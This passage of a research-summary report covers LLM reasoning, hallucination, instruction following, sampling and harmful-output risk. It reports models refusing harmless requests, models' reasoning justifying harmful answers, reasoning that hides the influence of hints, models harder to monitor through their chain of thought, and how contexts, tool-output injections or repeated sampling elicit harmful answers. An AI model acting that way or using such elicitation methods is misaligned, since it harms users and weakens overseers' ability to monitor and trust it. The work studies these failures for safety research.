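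On hard questions, voting can do harm more often than good. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested a small Qwen model and a small Llama model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Voting backfired on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other, although the Llama model was close to guessing at random. Choosing the best number of votes for each question with hindsight would have added 14 to 17 points to single-sample accuracy, though chance partly inflates that figure. The study found no way to make that choice in advance. Neither agreement among the samples nor the model's own probabilities predicted which questions voting would help with.

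Voting has a different benefit on factual questions. Zhao and colleagues found that 15 votes rarely improved accuracy much over one, but reduced wrong answers in all five models they tested, mostly through abstention. When voting removed an error by GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, the new response was "I don't know" 74% of the time and correct the other 26%.

### The same model with and without reasoning

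Wang and colleagues compared Qwen3's answers with and without reasoning on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, reasoning corrected a wrong answer on 11.74% of the questions and overturned a right one on 7.50%. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4%, but those two figures don't show how many answers changed. For this reason, *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), a separate study of voting, argues for counting corrections and new errors separately.

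All five Qwen3 models in the comparison scored higher overall with reasoning, with gains ranging from 6.9 points for the smallest to about 4 for the largest. When reasoning overturned a right answer, it often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because two samples taken in the same mode, with or without reasoning, can also disagree.

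Ordinary reinforcement learning does little to prevent such reversals when it compares reasoned answers only with one another, so Wang and colleagues put direct answers in the same comparison group. Suppose right answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1, and the model is right 90% of the time without reasoning but 50% with it. Reasoned answers alone would average 0, but a group with equal numbers of direct and reasoned answers averages 0.4. Measured against that average, a correct reasoned answer has an advantage of 0.6 instead of 1, and a wrong one has −1.4 instead of −1. Wang and colleagues report that this method improved factual reliability without reducing mathematical ability.

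The effect varies more between models in tests by Zhao and colleagues, who used 800 questions from SimpleQA and the 824 questions of FRAMES, which usually require several facts. Each cell in the next table gives the share of correct answers, then the share of wrong ones. The rest are abstentions.

| Model | SimpleQA, direct | SimpleQA, reasoning | FRAMES, direct | FRAMES, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
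| GPT-5 | 20.1% / 24.5% | 41.4% / 14.9% | 14.6% / 10.4% | 64.9% / 15.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.0% / 82.4% | 22.1% / 40.6% | 22.0% / 61.9% | 47.1% / 30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% / 29.1% | 22.4% / 48.1% | 16.9% / 25.1% | 32.8% / 25.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% / 37.5% | 25.9% / 46.3% | 50.4% / 42.0% | 52.8% / 37.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% / 77.1% | 3.3% / 30.0% | 8.3% / 64.3% | 17.0% / 37.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% / 48.6% | 3.4% / 33.1% | 8.6% / 37.0% | 18.3% / 34.1% |

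With reasoning, GPT-5 answered more SimpleQA questions, and the share of its answers that were right rose from 45% to 74%. Qwen3-8B also made far fewer errors, but only because it abstained more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 gave more right answers and more wrong ones on SimpleQA.

These gains came from turning on a modest amount of reasoning. Adding more usually improved accuracy only a little and sometimes led to many more errors. From the lowest to the highest setting, wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 9 points for GPT-5 and 25 points for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at the lowest setting. Grok-3 mini's errors instead fell by 4.4 points, mostly because it declined to answer more often.

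Researchers asked gpt-oss-20b when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of the AI association AAAI. The correct year is 1993. With little reasoning, the model considered several years and replied that it did not know. With more reasoning, it suggested 2005, invented a list of fellows and a CV entry to support that year, and answered 2005. The researchers call it confirmation bias when the model carries an early error forward and supports it with invented evidence. In their HalluHard study, Fan and colleagues also noted that longer reasoning adds claims, which creates more room for error.

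In newer models, too, the effect of reasoning depends on the task. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 with and without reasoning. Reasoning cut its errors about what a given text described from 3.7% to 1.7%, but raised its errors about what would happen next from 20.1% to 25.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rates moved in the same directions. A model can check its reasoning about a description against the text, but to predict what happens next it has to infer intermediate events, and each one may be wrong.

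Reasoning can also fail to correct an error. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B judged sources that contained either valid or impossible statistics. The models treated the two almost identically, with or without reasoning.

### OpenAI's o1 and o3

The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, April 2025) drew attention to factual errors in reasoning models. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 hallucinated at twice the rate of the older o1.

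| Model | PersonQA accuracy | PersonQA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more correct and more false ones. That is probably only part of the explanation. If the rate is the share of all questions answered wrongly, as the company's SimpleQA figures suggest, o1 answered 63% of the questions and got 25% of those wrong, while o3 answered 92% and got 36% of those wrong. o3's additional answers could still explain its larger share of errors if they were mostly on harder questions. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because both models reason before they answer.

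Not all later models show o3's pattern. The GPT-5 results above show that reasoning can cut errors substantially. But Anthropic reports a pattern like o3's for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September 2026. On factual questions without search, it abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error.

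### Harmful requests

Reasoning before answering can help a model recognise a harmful request, but it can also lead the model to justify answering it. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined the reasoning of Qwen3 and DeepSeek models on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes disguised requests. The three Qwen3 models they tested gave harmful answers to 34% to 39% of these prompts.

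In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases analysed, the model answered even though its reasoning had identified the risk. One model's reasoning described a question about building a bomb as dangerous, then suggested that the user might be a student. More often, in 57% to 59% of these cases, the reasoning concluded that adding a warning was enough. These figures do not show that the reasoning caused the harmful answers, because a model might have given the same answers without it.

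*SafeRBench* (2025) compared Qwen3 models with and without reasoning and found that the effect on safety depended on model size. Reasoning made the smallest and largest models less safe, but it made mid-sized ones safer, with more refusals. Reasoning can also make a commercial model too cautious. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, and reasoning raised the rate.

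Training can change what a model does after it notices a risk. Mao and colleagues rewrote the faulty parts of the Qwen3 models' reasoning and fine-tuned the models on the revised reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter model's average rate of harmful answers across five safety tests fell from 39.8% to 6.1%, while its average score on reasoning tests fell by less than one point.

### How training changes confidence

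Preference training inflates the probabilities that models give to their chosen answers, as the previous section described. Researchers can also measure a model's confidence at many points in its chain of thought. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. One learned by supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from a larger model, one by reinforcement learning and one by on-policy distillation.

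They measured confidence from the k most probable tokens at each position:

c = −(1/k) × Σ log p(token)

The score is high when one token dominates, because the other tokens then have tiny probabilities, whose logarithms are very negative. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.001 give a score of 3.46, while 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.80.

The first column of results below shows how well confidence before any reasoning predicted success. It gives the chance that a problem the model later solved had a higher confidence score than one it failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The other columns give average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

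| Further training | Prediction before reasoning | Majority vote | Vote among the 10% most confident chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's initial confidence was misleading because it tended to be higher on problems the model failed. Its predictive score was below 0.5 on all four sets, so reversing it would have made a better predictor than any of the others. Once the model had settled on an approach, its confidence became informative and was clearly higher for right chains than for wrong ones. After on-policy distillation, by contrast, confidence was useful early on, but later in the reasoning it was higher for wrong chains than for right ones.

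Supervised fine-tuning gave the best signal for when to abandon a chain of reasoning partway through. Stopping chains when the model's confidence in them fell raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 18.8% to 26.9% and used 30% of the tokens. These results show that the training method matters, but they come from one small model tested only on mathematics, so they don't establish a general ranking of methods.

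Other experiments suggest that developers can train this signal directly. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to estimate their confidence before and after reasoning. Afterwards, their confidence rose more on questions they answered correctly than on those they got wrong.

### Does the reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

The chain of thought that people often read as an explanation of the answer can be incomplete. In the sum at the start of this section, the answer depends on the reasoning r but also directly on the prompt x, so something in the prompt can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

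Researchers test this by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews several such experiments. In one, Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%. However, an unmentioned hint didn't necessarily influence the answer, since the model might have reached the same answer without it.

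The rates also depend on the grading method, so a single percentage for a model's faithfulness means little unless the method is given. Young applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the share of reasoning classed as faithful varied by 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to a user's opinion, agreement between two methods was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

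A stronger defence of written reasoning is that models often need it to reach the answer. GPT-5 got 14.6% of FRAMES questions right without reasoning and 64.9% with it, so the reasoning must have contributed to many of the correct answers. A model can easily use a hint without writing it down, because the hint can affect the answer in one step, but leaving out a long calculation would often make the answer wrong. Researchers can test this dependence by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes and seeing whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* cites such experiments on Claude models and notes that the results vary with the model and the task.

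Developers monitor models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, and some recent models make this harder. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

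## How far do system prompts and sampling settings shift the output?

A system prompt is text that a developer or operator places before the user's message. Sampling settings control how the software draws tokens from the model's probabilities. Neither changes the model's weights, but both can change the output a lot. A well-chosen system prompt can make careless answers many times rarer, though models follow it less reliably when instructions are numerous, conflict with each other, or appeared many turns earlier. Sampling settings that favor the most probable tokens remove most nonsense, but they can make a false answer more frequent if it was already the most probable one.

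### A system prompt as evidence

Base models learn that a text usually continues the way it began. A page that opens like a medical reference, for example, tends to continue like one. A system prompt is therefore evidence about what kind of text follows.

Suppose that a model without a system prompt answers some request carefully nine times for every careless answer. Suppose also that a certain system prompt is 100 times likelier to come before careful text than before careless text. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by this ratio:

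9/1 × 100 = 900/1

The careless share falls from 10% to 1 in 901, or about 0.1%. A second, independent instruction with the same ratio would reduce it to about 1 in 90,000. An instruction that only rephrased the first would have much less effect, because the two usually occur together.

The user's message is also evidence, and if it were 100 times more likely to come before careless text, it would cancel the system prompt's effect and return the odds to 9 to 1. Post-training strengthens the system prompt's effect by rewarding replies that obey it. A developer who edits the prompt changes the odds for every user at once, and some public chatbot failures began this way.

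### What the theorem of Wolf and colleagues proves

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this arithmetic into a theorem. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt. After a context s, the odds of ill-behaved text are

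α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

If each sentence of the context is e^β times likelier under P₋ than under P₊, each one multiplies the odds by e^β. Enough such sentences outweigh any α above zero. To state the result, the researchers score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume that P₋ scores at most γ on average, where γ is negative. Some context then exists that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

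(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the guaranteed context is 3.5 sentences long if α is one in a million and 4.9 if it is one in a billion, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences. A protective system prompt raises the guaranteed length roughly in proportion to its own length. The model's refusals earlier in a conversation have the same effect, because they are evidence for well-behaved text.

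The theorem makes the strong assumptions that P₋ stays ill-behaved in every context and that it keeps differing from P₊ sentence after sentence, so that the evidence adds up. An isolated bad sentence in the tail does not meet these conditions. The paper's abstract claims the result for any behaviour with a finite probability, which is broader than what the theorem proves. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence the model writes.

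Nobody can split a real model into these two parts, so the researchers used separately trained stand-ins to test the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, a model from 2023. The model's behaviour changed after about three sentences, close to the prediction, and a standard system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. They also estimated that β was five times larger in the chat model than in its base model. From this they conjecture that RLHF may make a behaviour rarer but also easier for a suitable context to bring out.

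The theorem is of little help in predicting ordinary use, because it proves that such a context exists but doesn't estimate how often people write one. Most questions are about equally likely to come before good and bad text, so they barely change the odds of one versus the other. A behaviour with a weight of one in a billion could be absent from millions of everyday conversations, yet someone who searched for the right context could still elicit it.

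### When instructions conflict

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who work at HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, ran the largest recent test of conflicting instructions in *IH-Benchmark*. They gave 32 model configurations 499 scenarios in which the user asks for something the system prompt rules out, such as a forbidden word. In another 1,824 scenarios, the conflicting instruction came from a tool's output, such as a web page the model opened for the user. The next table shows how often some of the models followed the higher-ranked instruction.

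| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

When the user's request was compatible with the system prompt, the models succeeded 96.6% of the time, so most failures came from conflicts between the two. The type of rule also mattered. Models stayed within permitted topics and opinions 93.8% of the time, but obeyed a ban on all tool calls only 53.2% of the time.

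McCauley and colleagues made the wording firmer by adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. Average compliance across 99 scenarios rose from 78.3% to 93.2%, and Qwen 3 235B's rose from 33.1% to 70.6%. Each scenario had only one user message, so these rates do not cover users who keep trying over several messages.

When two instructions conflict, putting one in the system prompt can make a model less likely to follow it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on 41 conflicts, with the opposing instructions either split between the system prompt and the user's message or both in the user's message. Two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B followed an instruction 15 to 29 percentage points less often when it was in the system prompt than when both were in the user's message.

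System prompts can also make a model worse at its task. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested 16 models that handle both images and text. Adding a system message cut their accuracy by 30% to 70%. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 83.1 to 52.4.

General encouragement in a system prompt seems to help little. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), urging models to follow instructions better did not improve their results, and some prompts that assigned a persona lowered reliability by up to 8.2%. A prompt that explains the task is more useful. *One Battle After Another* (2025) found that removing such a prompt made most models follow instructions less well over a conversation. Gemini 3 Pro declined the most, while Llama 4 improved by about 2%.

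### Many rules at once

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay and gave them 10 to 160 rules to follow. The rules included required and forbidden words, a word count and an exact closing sentence, and a program checked them all. The table shows the share of essays that obeyed every rule.

| Number of rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
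|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 91.9% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 59.4% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 31.2% | 11.9% |
| 80 | 0% | 1.9% | 0% |

Some decline is inevitable, because each added rule is another chance to fail. But if Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each of 40 rules as reliably as each of ten, and each independently of the others, about 77% of its essays would have passed. Only 23.8% did, even though most of the added rules were of an easier kind. Adding rules evidently makes the model less likely to follow the others.

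The measure is also strict, because if a model follows each of 40 rules 96.5% of the time, only about 24% of its essays would pass. Each cell is based on 160 essays, so zero passes is compatible with a true pass rate of up to about 2%.

Moving the 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two of the five models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 5.

In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) used a simpler task to measure how many rules GPT-4o mini could follow. Each rule was to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules before its share of correct replacements fell below 95%.

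Results like these depend on how the outputs are checked. Kutomanov cites an experiment with ten simultaneous instructions in which a language-model judge gave a score of 0.657 and a program gave 0.213. Studies that rely on such judges may therefore overstate how well models follow instructions.

### Long conversations

Models also follow instructions less accurately as a conversation goes on. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated 50-turn conversations in which a user set one or more rules for the style or format of replies and then asked everyday questions. Between the first turn and the last, the average accuracy of 11 models fell by 26% with one rule, 38% with three rules given at the start and 63% when the user added the rules one at a time. The accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model in the study, fell by 25% with three rules given at the start and 40%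 with rules added over time. When the user replaced an old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its initial level and then declined faster than before.

The user gave these rules, but a system prompt is at least as far back in the context. The simple evidence calculation does not predict the decline. A neutral question is equally likely to come before careful and careless text, so 50 such questions would leave the odds at 900 to 1.

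One proposed explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier tokens. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) credits Li and colleagues (2024) with the hypothesis that the system prompt receives less attention as the rest of the context grows. Consistent with this, repeating all the instructions at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points in an experiment that Kutomanov cites. The model's own mistakes probably contribute too, because a reply that breaks a rule is evidence that later replies will also break it.

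Models probably don't break rules only because they lose track of them. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) asked models to develop an idea while a user pressed for additions, then asked them to restate the original constraints. They could do so accurately even when their final proposals had stretched or broken at least one constraint.

Asking a model to keep its own list of rules can make its output worse. In *StateWise* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B followed 88.7% of the active rules at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. A system prompt instructing it to write out the current rules before each answer made every measure worse, and only 0.3% of the lists it wrote were correct. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model, and larger ones may keep better lists.

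Researchers disagree about how far the decline goes. *Drift No More?* (2025) models it as a random process that settles at a stable level instead of worsening indefinitely. A lower score at turn 50 than at turn 1 fits either view.

### Training models to rank instructions

Model developers can train a model to follow an explicit ranking of messages, usually called an instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's version ranks its own system messages first, then messages from the developer who builds the application, then user messages, then tool outputs. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the hierarchy as a procedure that starts with all possible replies and keeps those that the highest-ranked message allows. It then narrows the set with each lower message in turn, skipping any message that would leave no reply. If a developer asks for valid JSON and the user asks for French,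 the model should write French inside JSON. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should ignore the request.

The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning on conflicts that a program could grade. A model could score well by refusing everything, so they added harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure.

| Measure | Before | After |
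|---|---|---|
| Obeys system message against user | 84% | 95% |
| Obeys developer message against user | 83% | 95% |
| Obeys system message against developer | 86% | 86% |
| Average over 16 tests of the hierarchy | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Chat replies preferred to those of o1 | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Training removed about two-thirds of the model's failures in handling conflicts between system and user instructions. Scores on science and mathematics questions hardly changed, but users would probably like the replies slightly less. OpenAI ran this evaluation on its own model, partly with private tests.

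Reasoning before answering may matter as much as training. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), Qwen3-8B correctly handled 4.4% of conflicts involving tool outputs when it didn't reason first and 26.6% when it did. Stating the instruction ranking in the prompt raised this to 33.3%, and training on other kinds of conflict raised it to 38.7%.

Training also affects how models behave in long conversations. *DIAL* (2026) describes a method for adjusting how strongly a model follows an instruction. The method's score fell to 0.75 by the tenth turn when the model was trained only on single exchanges, but stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 when unrelated earlier turns were added before half the training requests.

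### Temperature and greedy decoding

Temperature changes the probabilities after the model has computed them. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

p′_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, which is equivalent to dividing the network's scores by T before applying softmax. Suppose three one-token answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A temperature of 0.5 squares these to 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum, 0.46, gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

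| Setting | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| Temperature 1 (unchanged) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 94% | 6% | 0.07% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Greedy decoding, the limit as the temperature approaches zero, always takes the most probable token. If the first answer in the table is false, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the error rate from at least 60% to at least 78%, and greedy decoding makes the error certain. Lowering the temperature also makes a harmful answer more likely if it is the most probable answer to a particular wording of a request.

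Real completions have many tokens, and the software applies the temperature to each token separately. Lowering the temperature can therefore favour a wrong answer even when the right one is more common overall. Suppose a model's false answer about bleach always begins with "They", which has a probability of 0.40, while its correct answers begin with "Bleach", "Mixing" or "Because", at 0.20 each. At temperature 1, the model is right 60% of the time. At 0.5, the probabilities are squared and then rescaled. The squares are 0.16 for the false opening and 0.04 for each correct one, so the model is right only 43% of the time. Under greedy decoding it is never right. Voting over several samples avoids this problem because it counts final answers, regardless of how they begin.

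### Cutting off improbable tokens

Truncation removes the least probable tokens before each draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, top-p sampling would drop the third answer in the example and rescale the other two to 67% and 33%.

Truncation gives the dropped tokens a probability of exactly zero at that step, but it selects tokens by probability, regardless of whether they lead to false or harmful output. It keeps a false answer with a probability of 0.30 and makes it more frequent, and it may remove a rare correct answer.

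*A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) describes two side effects of truncation. Like blocking forbidden tokens, truncation distorts the relative probabilities of the remaining texts, so a less desirable text can become more probable than a better one. If truncation removes the end-of-text token at every step, the text never ends.

### How absurd completions arise

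A completion can turn to nonsense when the software happens to draw a very improbable token. Such tokens are individually negligible, but there are many of them. If 100,000 unsuitable tokens each have a probability of one in ten billion, the chance of drawing one of them is 1 in 100,000 per token. Over a completion of 2,000 tokens, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^2000 ≈ 0.02

The model then has to continue a text that contains the odd token. The continuation may also be odd, because strange text often follows strange text.

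This calculation assumes that every token carries the same independent risk and that one slip ruins the text. Neither assumption is realistic. Slips are more likely where the model is unsure, and one may lead to another. If the average number of slips stays the same, clustering them leaves fewer completions with any, so 2% is an upper limit. If slips came in groups of five, about 0.4% of completions would contain one. Models can also recover by correcting themselves or ignoring the stray word. If they recovered from nine slips in ten, independent slips would ruin about 0.2% of completions.

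Temperature greatly affects this kind of failure. In the same example, suppose a single suitable token holds almost all the remaining probability. At temperature 1.5, the chance of drawing an unsuitable token rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 2%, and two out of three completions would contain at least one within 50 tokens. At temperature 0.5, the chance falls to about one in a quadrillion. Top-p sampling at 0.95 would remove these tokens.

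Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, can get stuck repeating a phrase. Once the phrase has appeared two or three times, another repetition becomes the most probable continuation, and each repetition makes the next more probable. Suppose the model has a 10% probability of leaving the loop after each round. Ordinary sampling would escape after ten rounds on average, but greedy decoding would continue until it reached the length limit, because leaving is never the most probable choice.

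Sampling at normal temperatures does not always prevent loops. Eliav observed Qwen models, at their default temperature, writing essays that repeated a short clause and never reached the required closing sentence. The risk is higher for very long answers. In LongGenBench, a test that asks for answers of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, about 45% of long answers degenerated into repetition, according to Kutomanov.

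### The trade-off between probability and quality

Many sampling methods rest on the idea that more probable text is better text. Tan and colleagues cite evidence that, for models without preference training, quality rises with probability up to a point and then falls. For models after RLHF, they derive a trade-off from the formula for the optimum of reward training. Taking logarithms gives

log p*(y) = log p₀(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

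where p₀ is again the model before reward training and β the weight of the KL penalty. In a large enough batch of samples from p*, the average of log p*(y) is almost always close to a fixed value. The averages of log p₀(y) and r(y)/β must therefore add up to nearly a constant, so if one is higher, the other must be lower. With β = 0.1, a batch whose average log p₀ is lower by 5 has an average reward that is higher by 0.5.

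The researchers tested this on a version of Llama 2 7B trained to be helpful. They combined five truncation methods with five temperatures and sampled 2,000 texts under each combination. Across batches, average probability under the earlier model and average reward had a correlation of −0.93. Higher temperatures, up to the maximum of 1.5, gave less probable text with higher rewards. But between individual texts, a more probable text tended to score better, with a rank correlation of 0.38.

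Both results can hold because one compares texts and the other compares whole batches. The correlation of −0.93 mostly reflects differences between only 25 settings, because the researchers created the 50,000 batches by repeatedly resampling the same 25 sets of texts. The derivation also assumes one fixed distribution, and it carries over to different temperatures only in special cases. Quality here means only the reward model's score, which can be high for a confident false answer.

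## How often does a refused request get a harmful answer when it is repeated?

A refused request rarely gets a harmful answer on any one repeat, but with some models, thousands of attempts will usually produce one. When researchers put 313 harmful requests to five open models 10,000 times each, the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer ranged from 18% to more than 99% across the models. Rewording a request can raise the risk far more than repeating it. Statistical methods can estimate risks too small to observe directly, but the best checks on the smallest estimates use artificial events rather than real harmful answers.

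### Ten thousand attempts at each request

Reward training usually leaves a harmful answer with some small probability, and the size of that probability differs from prompt to prompt. The query risk of a prompt is the probability that a model answers it with a harmful completion:

query risk = Σ_y p(y | prompt) × h(y)

Here h(y) is 1 if completion y is harmful and 0 if it is not.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied this risk in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. One request was for instructions on writing a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their bank details. None of the requests used a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's safeguards. Each model answered every request once under greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. A small language model trained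 as a judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted answers that scored 0.75 or more as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer under greedy decoding | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

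These percentages are shares of requests that got at least one harmful answer, not shares of all answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, 74.0% is about 232 requests. One harmful answer to each would be enough to produce that figure, and would amount to about one in 13,500 of the 3.13 million answers the model wrote. The true share of harmful answers must be higher, because some requests got a harmful answer long before the last attempt, but we can't tell from the table how much higher.

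If a request has a query risk of q, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k, as with pass@k.

| Query risk | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |

Repeating a request 10,000 times will usually produce at least one harmful answer if the risk per attempt is above 1 in 10,000, but usually won't if the risk is much lower. Even if none of the 10,000 attempts gets a harmful answer, the risk per attempt could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, the upper limit at 95% confidence.

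The jump from 1.6% to 74.0% also combines the effects of switching from greedy decoding to random sampling and of making 10,000 attempts. Under greedy decoding, a model that refuses a request would refuse it again however often someone asked. Random sampling can produce less probable answers, and 10,000 attempts give them many chances to appear. Neither figure measures how often a user who asks once at temperature 1 would get a harmful answer.

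Repeated sampling can reverse which of two models gives harmful answers to more requests. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request it gave them to more. For example, a hypothetical model A might have a 50% chance of answering harmfully on 5% of requests, while model B has a 1 in 5,000 chance on 80% of requests. Neither has any risk on the rest. If each request is sent once, A answers 2.5% harmfully and B only 0.016%. If each is sent 10,000 times, A answers 5% harmfully at least once and B 69%. A is therefore more dangerous when many people each ask once, but one person who keeps asking can get harmful answers to more requests from B.

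The judge's mistakes matter more here than in most tests. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would put about 63% of requests in the last column of the results even if every answer were a refusal. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests a lower error rate. If all of its 17.9% came from such mistakes, spread evenly over the requests, the judge would be wrong about once in 50,000 answers. At that rate, mistakes would account for only about 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points, although that model's wording may be harder to grade.

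Harmful answers also vary in how much they help. One answer, which the judge scored 0.75, warned that forging a passport is illegal and then began a general outline of how people do it. Since Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B are nearly the same size, the gap between them probably comes from their training.

### Estimating a risk from few samples

Direct sampling is very inefficient when harmful answers are rare. If the query risk is 1 in 10,000, a run of 500 answers has only a 5% chance of containing a harmful one. Most runs would give an estimate of zero, and a run with one harmful answer would give 1 in 500, 20 times too high.

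Angell and colleagues reduced this waste with importance sampling, a standard method for studying rare events. It draws samples from a model that errs more often, then reweights them to work out how often the original model would have erred. For each model under test, the researchers used an altered version of the same model that refused less often. If p(y) is the original model's probability for a completion and q(y) is the altered model's, then

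query risk = Σ_y p(y) × h(y) = Σ_y q(y) × ( p(y)/q(y) ) × h(y)

Each completion's weight is p(y)/q(y). The estimate is the average of the weight times h(y) over the samples from the altered model, so harmless samples count as zero.

Suppose 150 out of 500 samples from the altered model are harmful, which is 30%, and their average weight is 1/3000. That means the original model is typically about 3,000 times less likely to write them. The estimate is

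0.30 × 1/3000 = 1/10,000

It now rests on 150 harmful answers, where direct sampling would probably have found none.

The software can compute each weight exactly, because both models give a probability for every token. For each token, it divides the original model's probability by the altered model's, and the weight of a completion is the product of these ratios, so small differences build up. For an answer of 100 tokens, a weight of 1/3000 means the altered model gave each token only about 8% more probability on average. A more strongly altered model produces more harmful samples but resembles the original less, which makes the weights erratic. The researchers therefore tried a range of settings on a tenth of the requests and kept the one that seemed likely to give the most stable estimates.

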